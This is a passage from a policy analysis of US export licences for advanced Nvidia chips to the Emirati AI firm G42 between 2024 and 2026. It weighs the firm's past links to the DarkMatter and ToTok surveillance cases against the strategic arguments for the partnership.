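Microsoft appears to have taken the surveillance record more seriously than any other American company. Its agreement with G42 reportedly forbids using Microsoft's services and chips for surveillance. In a July 2024 letter, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, wrote of "productive conversations" with Microsoft about their concerns (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). Most of these concerns were about China, but the chairmen also mentioned G42's activity in "digital surveillance, defense, and biotechnology".

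The chairmen understood that Microsoft would limit what it gave G42 in the first phase of the deal. They wanted much stronger safeguards before a second phase, in which sensitive American technology would go to the UAE. They also asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42 before the partnership went any further. It was to cover G42's ties to the Chinese state and the risk of technology reaching China, but they did not ask for it to cover the company's ties to Emirati intelligence.

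OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco joined Stargate UAE the following year. Whether and how they weighed DarkMatter and ToTok is not public.

### The 2025 framework and its licences

The Trump administration moved much faster than Biden's. In March 2025 the foreign-investment panel cleared G42's investment in Cerebras, which competes with Nvidia. On May 13 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to the UAE and most other countries. Within days, the administration reached a preliminary agreement with the UAE.

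The agreement provided for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About 400,000 would go to data centres and projects managed by American companies, and 100,000 directly to G42, according to Middle East Eye. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that G42 would get far more computing power than Biden's rule would have allowed. The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

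According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said the UAE had also committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology". A group of Senate Democrats wasn't convinced and asked for more scrutiny. Nothing in the White House's wording would stop an approved Emirati agency from using the chips to spy on its critics.

The agreement then stalled over whether to sell chips directly to Sheikh Tahnoon's company. Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*, summarising the Journal, says that the officials were worried about China. Its headline calls Tahnoon the UAE's "spy chief", which might suggest instead that surveillance was the problem.

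The first approvals, reported in October 2025, included no chips for G42. In November, G42 received authorisation for the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, about a third of its planned share for one year. The UAE ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

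### DarkMatter and ToTok in Congress

Members of Congress have written about G42 several times, but only Mike Gallagher, a Republican, made much use of DarkMatter.

| Document | Authors | DarkMatter | ToTok | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the Commerce secretary, January 2024 | Gallagher (Republican) | Yes | No | China |
| Letter to the national security adviser, July 2024 | McCaul and Moolenaar (Republicans) | No | No | China |
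| Letter to a federal prosecutor, February 4, 2026 | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | No | No | Crypto stake, China |
| Letter to the Commerce Department's inspector general, February 11, 2026 | 15 House Democrats | No | No | Crypto stake, China |
| Senate Banking Committee minority report, 2026 | Democrats | No | Described but not named | Crypto stake, China |

On January 3, 2024, Gallagher, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 and a list of related companies for the Entity List. He first cited Xiao's leadership of Pegasus. He described its parent, DarkMatter, as "a corporate affiliate of G42" that made tools for spying on dissidents, journalists and politicians.

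Gallagher's description of DarkMatter as an "affiliate" overstates what the public evidence shows. He wrote about the company in the present tense, more than four years after its founder announced the sale of all its assets. He cited documents that the committee had reviewed, but his letter does not identify a shared owner or any other basis for the term.

Gallagher's list of companies includes Presight, Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology, and the Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus. He did not mention ToTok, but Beijing Yeecall was apparently the business behind YeeCall, the app whose code became ToTok. His staff had evidently followed some of the same corporate links that Bill Marczak traced in 2020.

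The list also includes five companies in mainland China and Hong Kong with "DarkMatter" or "Dark Matter" in their names. Gallagher did not explain how they were connected to the Emirati contractor. They may have been its subsidiaries or unrelated businesses with the same name, so the list alone is not good evidence that DarkMatter had a large Chinese operation.

Gallagher used DarkMatter mainly to support an argument about China. He feared that American technology would reach G42's Chinese affiliates and help Beijing's surveillance, and he did not ask for limits on UAE surveillance. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party publicised the letter six days later in *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), but its summary left out DarkMatter. Neither G42 nor the Commerce Department responded when The Washington Times (2024) asked about the letter.

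By 2026 most of the criticism came from Democrats and focused mainly on Emirati financial ties to the Trump family. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Aryam Investment 1, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. About $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies, and at least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board.

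The stake was not public when the chip agreement was announced that May. The Journal revealed it in January 2026. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee Gallagher had chaired, then wrote to the federal prosecutor in Delaware, where one of the Aryam companies was registered. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he raised the constitutional ban on officials taking payments from foreign states.

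A week later, 15 House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general whether the stake had influenced the export decisions. In their letter, published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), they wrote that officials had "greenlit" 100,000 chips for direct sale to G42. That number was G42's planned yearly share under the framework, but the November licence covered only 35,000.

The representatives also asked whether any US agency had objected to the sales, and why. A full answer could reveal whether anyone in government had raised DarkMatter or ToTok. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, one of the signatories, planned to investigate further once Democrats regained the majority, her office said. Democrats won the House in November 2026 and take control in January.

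The Senate report mentions ToTok in part of one sentence, in a section about G42's ties to the Chinese military. The Democrats may have kept the mention short because a payment to the president's family was a newer and simpler story than a calling app from 2019.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest, according to Outlook India. The timing is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the UAE got the chips because of the investment. The Biden administration had already decided to allow the UAE some advanced chips under strict conditions, and the cap that Trump removed had applied to most of the world.

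### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export purposes. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, advanced chips still need a licence to go to the UAE unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on it, according to the law firm Steptoe. Their approval has three important limits:

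- It covers advanced chips and related computing items. G42 and Core42 do not get the wider exemption, for military and other sensitive goods, that BIS gave the UAE government and eight American companies.
- It lapses on April 6, 2027, the deadline for the two to become US companies or apply again, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- It does not override the separate restrictions on particular uses and users. BIS could therefore still put G42 on the Entity List, as Gallagher wanted.

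BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the change, citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its controls on sensitive goods. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to Iran. The rule does not mention surveillance, DarkMatter or ToTok.

BIS will consider other Emirati companies' "compliance capabilities and track record" if they apply for the wider exemption. This provision is the closest BIS comes to a test of past conduct, though in context "track record" probably means their record of obeying export rules. BIS did not say whether it would consider the same factors if G42 had to apply again for chips.

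The rule may make it easier for the Emirati state to buy some policing equipment. Its wider exemption lets government agencies receive, under certain conditions, some goods that the US restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category meant partly to keep police equipment away from governments that abuse human rights. G42 does not benefit directly. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving Sheikh Tahnoon's investment firm, MGX.

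Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the decision, which the company says will strengthen AI security, according to the headline of Combs's article.

The rule itself does little to support Al Kaissi's claim, because it adds no new security duties for G42. The government usually attaches such duties to individual licences, and G42 no longer needs licences for new chips. The claim would be more convincing if the two governments had agreed to other, unpublished conditions, or if becoming a US company exposed G42 to stricter oversight.

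### Past conduct or present interests

The case for judging G42 by its past depends largely on Xiao and Sheikh Tahnoon, who were both already tied to the company when it owned ToTok's registered shares. They would probably decide how it responded to a secret request for a customer's data today. Gallagher argued similarly, citing Xiao's time at Pegasus as a reason to restrict G42, and Senate Banking Democrats did much the same with ToTok. But Gallagher and the Democrats were chiefly worried about China, and neither argued that surveillance alone should disqualify the company.

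*Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns more broadly that exported AI could be used for surveillance or repression in the Gulf. That risk comes from the governments, so replacing G42's managers would not remove it.

ToTok is a more relevant precedent than DarkMatter because G42 held shares in ToTok, and no public evidence shows that Xiao took part in Project Raven. But the claim that the UAE government received ToTok users' data still depends on unnamed officials, so anyone who judges G42 by its past conduct is relying partly on an unproven allegation.

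G42's dealings with China are also evidence that its past conduct may not predict what it will do next. In early 2023 its record suggested that it would keep its Huawei equipment, but by the following year it had removed much of that equipment under the same chairman and chief executive. They changed course when access to American chips depended on it. No one is known to have made access to chips conditional on leaving Emirati critics alone, so they have had no comparable reason to change course on surveillance.

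Supporters of the partnership put more weight on its strategic benefits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the 2025 agreement a "major milestone" towards American dominance in AI. According to CSIS, some experts in Washington think that America's lead in chips could draw the UAE away from China. The UAE is seeking security as well as money. Gulf states hope that the US will protect them if its technology companies depend on them, and Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that "AI is the mother of all insurance policies".

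This is a good argument about diversion, but it applies much less to surveillance, because Washington has given the UAE little reason to think that reading a dissident's messages would damage relations.

The US also has less leverage over G42 than it seems to. It can refuse to sell the company more chips but cannot easily take back those already in Abu Dhabi. Cutting G42 off would hurt American companies, annoy an ally in the conflict with Iran and affect a business partner of the president's family. Sheikh Tahnoon may reasonably doubt that Washington would do so for anything less than a serious leak to China.

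Some evidence supports the claim that exclusion would push Abu Dhabi towards Beijing. After the US tightened its rules in late 2023, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI systems with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. The American Security Project, another think tank, argues that China could use its systems in the Gulf for its own surveillance. For an Emirati activist, a Chinese system with no usage rules could well be worse than an American one whose rules are poorly enforced.

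But ECFR also notes that Gulf policymakers preferred American technology. If so, the US could probably have asked for more before the UAE turned elsewhere. It also had options between excluding the UAE and supplying G42 directly. Under the 2025 framework, four-fifths of the chips were meant for projects managed by American companies, and Washington could have sent the remaining fifth to those companies too. Some US officials reportedly wanted roughly this.

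Audits have the same gap as the 2023 demands, since the one Sheikh Tahnoon accepted was meant to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners.

No public evidence shows that G42 has misused an American system it hosts, and this counts in its favour. The lack of evidence is more reassuring about diversion to China than about surveillance, because the CIA and outside auditors have been looking for diversion, while no one is known to be looking for surveillance by an approved Emirati customer. G42's record is also short, since the US authorised its first large direct purchase only in November 2025.

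Mozilla faced a similar argument about DarkMatter's web certificates in 2019 and decided not to wait for proof of misuse. In the absence of such proof, the US government has so far let G42 host US AI, but it could ask for more evidence when the April 2027 deadline comes. For example, it could make renewal depend on an outside audit of what happened to ToTok's servers. If G42 were willing to allow an audit, that would be better evidence than either side has now.
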